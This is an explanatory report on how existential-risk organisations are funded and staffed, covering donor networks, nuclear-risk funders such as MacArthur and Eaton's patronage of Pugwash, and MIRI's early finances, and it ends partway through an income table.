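# How organisations working on existential risk are funded and staffed, and the part played by donor and volunteer networks

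## What these organisations are and how they depend on money and people

Organisations working on existential risk try to understand or prevent events that could end humanity's future, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Most are small nonprofits that sell little or nothing, so they depend on donations and on people who specifically want to do this work. Whoever provides the money or the people can change what an organisation does.

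The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The loss of potential has to be permanent, so Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the definition should cover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a catastrophe depends on what actually happens or on how far expected prospects fall, and whether the thing lost is potential or expected value. Donors face a similar problem when deciding whether a nuclear war with many survivors counts, since the answer depends on how they rate the survivors' chances of rebuilding.

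### Five kinds of organisation

Research institutes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, produce papers and books. Bostrom founded that institute in 2005, according to LessWrong's *Existential risk*. Policy groups, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), turn research into proposals for governments. Campaign groups address the public and pressure decision-makers; PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, organises street protests. Training programmes prepare newcomers for jobs in the field, as BlueDot Impact has done with its courses since 2022. Grantmakers investigate proposals and decide or recommend which ones receive a donor's money. The largest grantmaker in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which gave over $400 million to that cause in 2025.

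Organisations change from one kind to another, often because a funder suggests it. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought IAPS was well placed to train people in practical policy skills and proposed that it add a fellowship to its research. IAPS had already considered the idea, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* credits Hazell's advice and grant with persuading it to go ahead. BlueDot, which runs courses, has moved further by becoming a grantmaker itself. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of donors. Both courses and fellowships count as field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number of people and organisations working on a problem rather than to address the problem directly.

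### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or time. It took shape between 2009 and 2011, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. An American branch grew from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later became Coefficient Giving. Effective altruists compare causes by how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how easily extra effort would reduce it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* explains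 that this approach leads to a concern with extinction because, if a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today, and far more people may live in the future than live now, even a small risk to all of them outweighs most other problems. The same entry records two objections, that we owe more to people already alive, and that the risks are too unlikely and too poorly understood to be a good use of resources. The movement has no membership list, and people join by taking the pledge, joining a local group, going to conferences or working for one of the organisations. The same network therefore supplies donors, job applicants and the people who vouch for those applicants.

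The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around LessWrong, a website that grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and opened in 2009. Its members try to hold beliefs as probabilities, revise them on evidence and catch systematic errors in their own thinking. They worried about AI early, since Yudkowsky had argued for years that a machine much smarter than people would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. Membership is even looser. People post, other readers comment and vote, and the reputations they build may lead to meetups, shared houses in Berkeley, jobs and influence over funding. Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, are among fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a funding scheme launched in 2026 that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. The two communities overlap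 heavily, though many people in one don't like the other.

### The forms that money takes

An unrestricted grant lets a director hire, change subject or pay the rent through a bad year without asking the funder. The recipient of a restricted grant must spend it on a named project, even if better ideas come along later. 80,000 Hours describes other arrangements, in which a grantmaker funds only part of an organisation's work, promises more money if the team reaches certain milestones, or backs the team for a different project. A grant's length matters as much as its restrictions. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to BlueDot, $25.6 million of general support over three years, lets BlueDot's managers plan further ahead than a one-year unrestricted grant would.

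Announced funding may also never arrive. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that draws on a few wealthy donors, withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements it found objectionable. Manifund reports that the fund's donors declined to pay the remainder, though an earlier grant had already gone out. Money already received is also at risk if the donor is a firm that later goes bankrupt, because its estate may attempt a clawback, the recovery of sums the firm paid out before it failed.

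An endowment gives an organisation the strongest protection, because it can invest a large sum and live on the returns without needing anyone's continuing approval. But the amount needed is daunting. At a withdrawal rate of 5% a year, an annual budget of $2 million requires $40 million of capital.

Some arrangements put another party between donor and recipient. With a donor-advised fund, the donor pays money into a charitable account, gives up legal ownership of it and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends recipients later, perhaps after several years. The recipient gets an ordinary gift, sometimes without learning who recommended it. In regranting, a donor gives individuals a budget from which they make grants on the donor's behalf. On Manifund's platform, these regrantors decide independently and money can arrive within days, which suits an unknown person with a small project.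 The donor still decides whether to renew the regrantor's budget.

Many funders pay only registered charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors leery of supporting grassroots organizing need to rethink how they evaluate* points out that this rule excludes many grassroots groups, which often stay informal on purpose. Projects without their own legal status can get around the rule by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds money and employs staff for them. A project can then start within weeks and receive tax-deductible gifts, but the sponsor holds its money, and the sponsor's problems also affect the project.

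Legal form matters most for groups that want to change the law in the United States. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation from their taxable income, and foundations and donor-advised funds give to such organisations readily. However, a 501(c)(3) may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits. If it opts for the fixed spending test, it may use up to a fifth of its first $500,000 of spending on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction, so it has fewer potential donors. Some groups run one of each. They must keep the accounts separate, and they may find that a donor willing to fund research will not fund the lobbying that would put it to use.

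### What sociology would lead one to expect

Until the 1970s most American sociologists thought social movements arose from grievance, as people grew angry, came to share a belief about the cause, and acted. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that any society contains enough discontent to support a movement, and asked who gathers the money and labour. They took up a problem raised by the economist Mancur Olson. A movement seeks benefits that everyone will enjoy whether or not they helped, so few people will contribute unless an organisation offers them something more, such as a salary, a career or good company.

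McCarthy and Zald called those who give money or time to an organisation its constituents, and those who give without standing to benefit directly its conscience constituents. A professional movement organisation seeks money mainly from sympathisers who would be conscience constituents, and asks few of them to do any work. These terms do not fit existential risk perfectly, because a donor who fears extinction does stand to benefit from preventing it. But on the long-term argument nearly all the beneficiaries are unborn, so they cannot pay, protest or object to being misrepresented. McCarthy and Zald had already recognised that an organisation with no beneficiaries among its supporters will have trouble explaining how it can legitimately speak for the people it is meant to benefit.

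Several of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses apply directly to existential-risk organisations. They proposed that organisations multiply as sympathetic people grow richer, regardless of how much money the beneficiaries have. Organisations with larger incomes employ more professional staff, and as the number of organisations grows, people can build careers by moving among them. Competition for funds pushes new organisations towards narrower goals. Donors who never meet other supporters give less steadily than those with friends in the cause, and McCarthy and Zald thought conscience constituents "fickle because they have wide-ranging concerns". These hypotheses imply that the growth and decline of existential-risk organisations would depend more on the wealth and interests of a few rich sympathisers than on public alarm, and that organisations with a donor community would have steadier incomes.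 McCarthy and Zald described their theory as partial and drew mostly on American organisations of the left. A sociology reading list from the University of Wisconsin, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, describes some of the hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful, which seems fair.

Resource dependence is the theory that whoever controls a resource an organisation cannot replace gains power over what that organisation does. Its main statement is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace its core idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. A resource may matter because it makes up much of the budget, or because work stops without it. A fiscal sponsor, for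 example, may cost a project little, but without one the staff have no employer.

Pfeffer and Salancik supported the theory with two studies of business. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more profit to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. American defence contractors that depended more on government replied more positively to women seeking jobs, when the government was pressing affirmative action on them. Both results are correlations, and neither concerns charities. Davis and Cobb add that the book's analyses of mergers and shared directors used figures for whole industries, which may be a poor guide to how a single firm behaves.

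Organisations can resist dependence, from the least confining way to the most, by keeping several suppliers, growing large, joining associations, forming alliances, giving the powerful party a seat on the board, or merging. A nonprofit with one main funder can therefore be expected to look for others and to avoid offending the one it has until it finds them. The Astralis Foundation, a European grantmaker, is designed to have several sources of money. Manifund reports that Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Funders can also depend on the organisations they fund. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that a shortage of staff limits how much they give, and a funder with more money than it can place needs good applicants. A strong research team with offers from several funders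 has bargaining power that a new campaign group lacks.

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examined donors' influence on the US civil rights movement by combining newspaper data on protest with funding records. The lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014) summarise its findings. Protest came before outside money. Funders then favoured the more moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, once disruption had declined. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that patronage had channelled the movement towards moderate, professional forms. But they also found that some money went to known militants, apparently to help them, and that funding did not seem to distract the movement from its "Black power" agenda.

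Channelling can happen in two ways, and evidence for one does not establish the other. Funders may pick organisations that were already moderate. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, by Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, found that over half of all foundation grants to American environmental groups went to the top 20 recipients, a third of which had been leading recipients for more than five decades. This can happen without anyone intending it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that most foundation decision-makers come from advocacy, law and philanthropy, and may favour the methods they know. Alternatively, an organisation may change its work to suit the money, which can be shown only by following that organisation over time. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis, speaking to Grossmann in *How philanthropy diverts social movements*, argues that philanthropy moved the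 National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from its early fight against lynching and mob violence towards lawsuits over education.

In AI safety, unlike in the civil rights movement, research institutes and their donors were in place well before anyone marched. Channelling would therefore affect who gets paid more than it would tame an existing protest movement. Institutes and policy groups would be funded first, while protesters would receive little money, and late, with some softening their tone to qualify. Herbert Haines, whose work on civil rights funding *Organizational Issues* also summarises, found that money for moderates rose as radicals grew more militant, and attributed the rise to that militancy. If the same is true in AI safety, protests against AI companies may bring more funding to think tanks.

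### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case below: who can cut off the organisation's funding, where its staff come from, whom it addresses in public, and what it can safely refuse or criticise.

A donor, a grantmaker who advises the donor, a fiscal sponsor, a host university or a bankruptcy court may be able to cut off an organisation's money. The effect depends on how much of the budget each controls, how soon the loss would affect the organisation, and whether anyone else would replace the money. For a group that runs on volunteers, the closest equivalent is a dispute that makes them leave.

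Funders often supply people as well as money. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about doing a "decent amount of targeted headhunting, especially for board roles". In the business cases, a dependent firm offers its supplier a board seat to secure support, whereas here the funder may find the board member. An organisation with five funders is less independent than it appears from its accounts if all its staff, and the people judging its applications, came through the same courses and conferences.

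An organisation's public audience may be officials, academics, the readers of one website or anyone with a phone. This audience affects which legal form fits and which donors take an interest, and it determines whether the organisation could replace a large gift with many small ones.

Whether an organisation is willing to refuse a donor's money or criticise the donor is the hardest thing to judge from outside. An organisation that never criticises its funder may be afraid to, or may agree with it, particularly when both belong to the same movement. Turning down a gift or publicly attacking a policy the donor favours is better evidence of independence, especially if the organisation lost something by doing so. The question matters most when the money comes from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), or from their staff. Disclosure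 helps readers judge an organisation's independence but doesn't prove it. For example, 80,000 Hours opens its recommendation of grantmaking as a career by stating that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and the writer's former employer.

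## Nuclear-risk organisations: foundation money without a donor movement

Scientists founded the oldest existential-risk organisations to prevent nuclear war, more than sixty years before effective altruism took shape. These organisations never developed a donor community like the one around Giving What We Can. A few rich individuals, and later a handful of foundations, paid for most of the work. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, probably the largest of those foundations, announced that it would stop funding nuclear work.

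### The scientists and Cyrus Eaton

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. The Nuclear Museum lists Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith among the Bulletin's founders. Some atomic scientists soon asked the public for money. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that a nine-man committee under Einstein was launching a $1 million campaign to inform people about atomic energy. In a 1947 fundraising letter for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Einstein wrote that control was possible only "through the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world".

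The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, began with one rich man's money. Sachse (2020) describes their origins in *Patronage Impossible*, drawing on the organisers' letters. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Einstein, that called for such a conference. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with interests in steel, coal and railways, offered to pay if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer, but wanted the conference in Monte Carlo. Russell's circle found both conditions unacceptable and planned to meet in New Delhi. When the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, they accepted Eaton's offer. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came to the lodge in July 1957.

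Eaton alone funded the first two conferences, and his office also did the administration. At the second, his assistant Betty Royon and a young radiobiologist, Patricia Lindop, processed nearly 1,000 pages of material. In July 1959 the organisers tried to run a meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or staff. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who did most of the organising, thought it was less effective than earlier meetings, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". The organisers returned to Eaton's lodge the next month.

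Eaton's personal diplomacy worried the American organisers. He corresponded with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, urged Americans in the New York Herald Tribune to meet the Soviets half-way, attended almost every conference and talked freely to reporters about all of it. The organisers feared that they looked like "Eaton's puppets", which could damage a scientist's career in the United States of the 1950s. They also thought the association put off other American sponsors. In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues replied in the Bulletin, which Rabinowitch edited, that Eaton had neither initiated the conferences nor decided their content, that he would fund no more of them, and that he could come only as a guest. The Americans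 also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but failed.

This was a real refusal of money, though the organisers had prepared for it. Rabinowitch had complained about Eaton in private since November 1957. For the 1958 conference in Austria, the organisers obtained public funds, and about a dozen sponsors gave $24,000 towards the Americans' travel, including $10,000 still from Eaton. Resource dependence theory would predict this search for other funders while avoiding an open quarrel. But the organisers also depended on the trust of governments, and Eaton's support was eroding that trust. Eaton needed them too, since eminent scientists gave his views an authority he could not easily get elsewhere. A single patron therefore had less power over Pugwash than its early accounts suggest.

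### MacArthur's exit

Foundations later took over much of the funding of expert groups. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, to estimate that private philanthropy spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues. MacArthur's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, or nearly a third of that. Toma, who had worked at the association, was arguing for more nuclear funding, and a fund interested in the timing of philanthropy partly paid for the paper. MacArthur's own evaluators counted 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million, or about $17.5 million a year. Some recipients had few other major funders, so they depended on MacArthur far more than its share of the field's funding suggests.

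From 2015 MacArthur ran its nuclear grantmaking as a "Big Bet", a programme with an ambitious goal, a time limit and a midpoint review. The goal was to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. The plan required a stronger system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, followed by an agreement on the materials by 2030.

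Gienapp, Chew and colleagues reviewed the programme for MacArthur in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020). They found that grantees had produced credible proposals, kept talks going between hostile governments and contributed to some national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and funding for research into running American naval submarines on less dangerous fuel. But the treaties were collapsing. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and an arms control treaty with Russia, and the evaluators saw no clear way for the grantees' work to achieve either the 2025 or the 2030 goal.

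MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The reason it gave in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* closely follows the evaluators' language: "We did not see a line of sight" to the goals within the Big Bet's timeframe.

The evaluation supports that statement, but leaving was not the only sensible response to its findings. Gienapp and colleagues thought the limited progress might reflect hostile politics, inadequate data or gaps in MacArthur's own account of how grants would lead to treaties. They also listed opportunities for further work, and a funder could have read the same report and chosen a more modest goal. On its web page about the programme, *Nuclear Challenges*, MacArthur credits the grantees with "a significant impact". They had done much of what expert groups can do, but they lost the money because their work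 was not going to produce a global agreement in time.

MacArthur left gradually, spending roughly another $30 million on a closing programme, including $12.8 million of flexible support for ten organisations that it considered the field's basic infrastructure. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half had found some, though it could be a small fraction of what they were losing. Most doubted that they could keep working as before. A couple described their organisation or the field as in crisis, and a couple were confident.

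The effect on staff is harder to measure, and the evaluators give no count of jobs lost. A few grantees told them that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had given 13 grantees $5.5 million to bring new people and perspectives into the field, so its departure probably undid some of that work. Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence, but the interviews ended just as the money ran out, so they could hardly confirm or refute that. Grantees of several programmes that MacArthur was closing told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties.

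### Who has filled the gap

In 2022 Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and also funds AI safety, was expected to give about $10 million a year. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* announced initial grants of up to $10 million, with $1.6 million already committed to the Council on Strategic Risks, a research group. But in December 2022 Longview changed the total to "to be determined" while it looked for new funders.

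Longview now runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and belongs to the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. It formed the consortium in 2025 with the foundation PAX sapiens and with Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs promise to donate part of the proceeds from selling their companies. The Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined later. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* states that the consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications, including more than $68 million in promising proposals, and awarded $5.4 million. The promising proposals totalled more than Toma's estimate of annual private nuclear funding, although some would have covered several years' work. The members opened another round in April 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

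The Carnegie Corporation of New York remains the other large foundation in the field. In one recent batch it gave $8.2 million to twenty organisations, in grants of $300,000 to $800,000. Eight of those grants came through the consortium's call, so adding Carnegie's total to the consortium's would count some money twice. Even that inflated sum, $13.6 million, is less than MacArthur used to give in an average year, and Carnegie was already a major funder before MacArthur left. The awards that can be traced therefore still leave a large gap.

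Other support is more scattered. Ploughshares, a nuclear grantmaker that has to raise its money from donors, still makes grants and lists field-building among its activities in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In the *2025 NTI Annual Impact Report* (2026), the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington policy group, thanks Coefficient Giving, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation and Carnegie, which has renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Some of the replacement money thus comes from effective altruism's donors, though their advisers often have long experience in the field. Carl Robichaud, who leads Longview's nuclear programme, spent more than a decade running nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie.

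### How the Bulletin spread its income

People have long moved between the Bulletin and its funders. Ruth Adams edited the Bulletin and later directed MacArthur's peace and security programme. Victor Rabinowitch, the founding editor's son, became a vice president at MacArthur and then chaired the Bulletin's board. In 2005 he persuaded Kennette Benedict, who had spent almost twenty years at MacArthur, to become the Bulletin's executive director.

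Benedict told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that when she joined the organisation it was about $30,000 short of the next month's payroll. Before leaving MacArthur she had secured a promise of support from its president, but the grant money had not arrived. A former colleague offered $3,000 and told her to ring ten friends and ask each for the same amount. She raised roughly the full sum in a week. Grants followed from MacArthur, Carnegie, the Lounsbery Foundation and NATO, the last through a board member who had been an ambassador, and the University of Chicago provided free offices. Her contacts had saved the Bulletin, so a group whose director lacks such contacts could not easily follow its example.

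Benedict also gave more prominence to the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, and moved the magazine online. By 2025 the Bulletin's income was more varied. Of its $3.5 million in revenue, 34% came from donors, 23% from donated goods and services, 19% from foundation grants, 12% from restricted gifts received earlier and 8% from the magazine, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It also has reserves and investments. These categories suggest that no foundation could suddenly close the Bulletin by withdrawing its money, though they don't show how much the largest single donor gives. The donors are not a mass movement. One evening event, whose leading sponsors included the former California governor Jerry Brown, raised more than $235,000.

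### Why disarmament movements did not pay for the experts

Nuclear weapons have produced mass movements. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in 1957–58, and the American Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s called for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Yet Toma thinks that little has changed since the Freeze, and that there are still only a few poorly funded grassroots groups, a small number of think tanks and a handful of funders.

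Nuclear-risk organisations lacked a donor movement partly because many experts preferred to address governments. At their first committee meeting in 1957, the Pugwash organisers wanted to influence governments, connect scientists across the blocs and educate the public. By 1959 Rabinowitch was telling Rotblat that one could rouse world opinion without worrying about respectability, but that "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable" for carrying messages between governments, which mattered more to him. Most Western scientists who answered a Pugwash questionnaire also favoured small meetings, though only about 20% replied. Russell drifted away from Pugwash towards public protest. Sachse records that in 1960 Rotblat was concerned about complaints that outsiders knew very little about Pugwash. People who had barely heard of the conferences and could not attend them were unlikely to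 donate regularly.

The two groups also wanted different things, and someone who marched to abolish nuclear weapons had no obvious reason to pay for a study of submarine fuel. Volunteers mostly gave time, which helps a march but cannot cover a researcher's salary, and public alarm comes and goes. The pattern continues at the Bulletin, where one article about the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 drew some 430,000 views, while the magazine brought in only about $280,000 all year.

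Foundation funding probably reinforced the separation. An expert group with a multi-year grant had less need to spend money on recruiting small donors. American law also bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, which made research and dialogue easier to fund than a campaign for legislation. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators concluded in 2024 that the field "has not engaged the public in building political power" behind its policies. Foundations do pay to inform the public, but this does not in itself recruit members for any organisation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* (2025), for example, records a two-year grant for opinion pieces on nuclear threats.

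The Union of Concerned Scientists is an exception. This American science advocacy group has a budget of around $50 million and reports more than 100,000 supporters. Individuals supplied 86.6% of its donor revenue, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. So ordinary donors will fund expertise, at least when an organisation asks them to join. The group also works on climate change and other subjects, which may keep members giving when nuclear war is out of the news, so a purely nuclear group might not do as well.

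### Resource dependence and a funder that leaves

Resource dependence theory explains well why MacArthur's departure hurt groups that could not replace its grants, but it is less helpful about what those groups should have done. It assumes that the powerful party wants something, so a dependent organisation can comply, bargain or look elsewhere. MacArthur was not asking for anything that would have persuaded it to stay, so the groups could only look for other funders, and there were few.

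MacArthur may have shaped its grantees' work before it left. It concentrated on nuclear materials, and after 2017 it put more money into protecting the treaty system. Groups that wanted grants had a reason to fit those priorities, but the evaluators studied what the grants achieved, not whether any group changed direction to get them. The case is therefore good evidence that a funder can cause a crisis by leaving, but much weaker evidence that it can influence what its grantees work on.

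The theory would also predict that grantees will be cautious about criticising a funder. The grantees whom Inside Philanthropy interviewed were all grateful to MacArthur, which had helped some of them find other money. They may have been sincere, or they may have known that potential funders would read what they said. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* has a blunter title, though its text praises MacArthur as one of the field's most important supporters. MacArthur had already decided to leave the field by then, so criticising it was less risky than it would have been a year earlier.

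## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an organisation built on its readers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. When it started, it had no eminent scientists who could talk to governments, as the nuclear groups did, and no foundation funding, which those groups later received. It found many of its early donors and staff among people who read its founder's writing online.

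### How readers became donors and staff

Eliezer Yudkowsky started the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He originally wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people, but came to think they could be disastrous. By 2005 the institute was working on how to make them safe. Hardly any AI researchers were interested, so the institute had to create its own audience.

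In 2006 the institute began holding the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning at the core of LessWrong, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Little of this was research. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. He said the institute had lacked both until very recently, so it had mostly built a movement. He credited the novel with catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists, and the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member.

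The records show the same overlap. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of people who have given $5,000 or more, includes Nate Soares, now the institute's president, and at least three others who appear as paid staff in the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Edwin Evans, who has given $639,196, chaired the board for years. Blake Borgeson, whose $300,000 donation MIRI (2016) announced, was a director by 2018.

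Workshops let readers try the work before anyone hired them. The institute helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills at residential workshops. CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon had managed MIRI's visiting fellows programme and still sits on its board. MIRI also ran its own workshops on mathematical problems. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser described looking for technical people who might attend, and said that Paul Christiano was developing work from the November 2012 workshop. Christiano later advised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on the quality of MIRI's research.

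Later programmes reached beyond LessWrong's keenest readers. A 2019 grant helped pay for summer fellowships, internships and workshops for computer scientists. Another grant, of $150,000, paid stipends to programmers who wanted to leave their jobs for three to six months and move into AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy.

### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell's readers repeatedly asked it to evaluate the institute. GiveWell (2010) published Holden Karnofsky's view that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, although he thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

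Karnofsky first objected to the institute's plan for "Friendly" AI, a superhuman machine whose goals would match human values. He thought that switching on such a machine would end in catastrophe more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. Those people would be relying on a complex, untested theory, and the institute itself said that a small mistake would be fatal.

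Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense: it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent carries out the best-scoring action itself. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could run as a tool, and might then help people work out how to build a safe agent. His last objection was that AI would probably develop in ways nobody had foreseen, which would make the institute's theories irrelevant.

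Muehlhauser replied that tools had hidden dangers too, and that finding them would take the same experts the institute wanted to recruit. Agents are also more useful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described routinely giving programs the power to act once they answered a question reliably, to avoid having to supervise them. This is a good argument against relying on everyone to stop at tools, but it does not show that the institute's theory would have helped.

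The criticism of the organisation was harder to answer. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, and suspected that Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known supporters, disagreed with the institute's main claims. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had achieved little to show it and published little research. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money, and suggested that those set on funding work on existential risk put it in a donor-advised fund until a better option came along.

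Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of this, especially about past competence. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the board had expected to suffer for disclosing the theft but disclosed it anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers often move from one nonprofit to the next when nobody reports them.

Many LessWrong readers admired the critique, and one wrote that Karnofsky was the type of person the institute desperately needed to hire. But readers do not seem to have followed its advice against donating. Contributions to the institute rose from $664,000 in 2011 to $1.0 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013, though they might have risen faster without the critique.

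### What changed in the management

The institute had begun fixing some of these problems before Karnofsky wrote. Staff had consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. The institute had also produced a strategic plan and started monthly progress reports. Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, said the method was to read what experts advised, ask people who had solved the same problem, and do what they said. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

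Yudkowsky admitted that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization" and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donors had kept the organisation going until it found Muehlhauser. Recruiting from readers had probably contributed to the shortage of people who could run it. According to one commenter, the scoring system for visiting fellows rewarded conference papers and votes on LessWrong, but no administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people lifts.

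In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, along with its own name and web domain, to Singularity University. The following month the institute renamed itself MIRI and concentrated on technical research. Expenses fell from $1.3 million to $0.7 million in a year. The narrower programme dealt with Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's activities did not match its goals, though the complaint may not have prompted the change. But MIRI had also given up a conference that brought in new people and probably most of its earned income.

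Readers also wanted better accounts. One said that a friend studying accounting would never give to an organisation without an outside audit. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists accountants' reviews, which are less thorough than audits, for 2012 to 2015, and audits from 2016. Yudkowsky had told readers that charities normally start commissioning audits when donations reach $2 million a year, and MIRI passed that level in 2016. Growth in its income is therefore the more likely reason for the audits, though readers' questions may have encouraged the earlier reviews.

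### Income from 2010 to 2024

ProPublica's figures show how unevenly the money arrived. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
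| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
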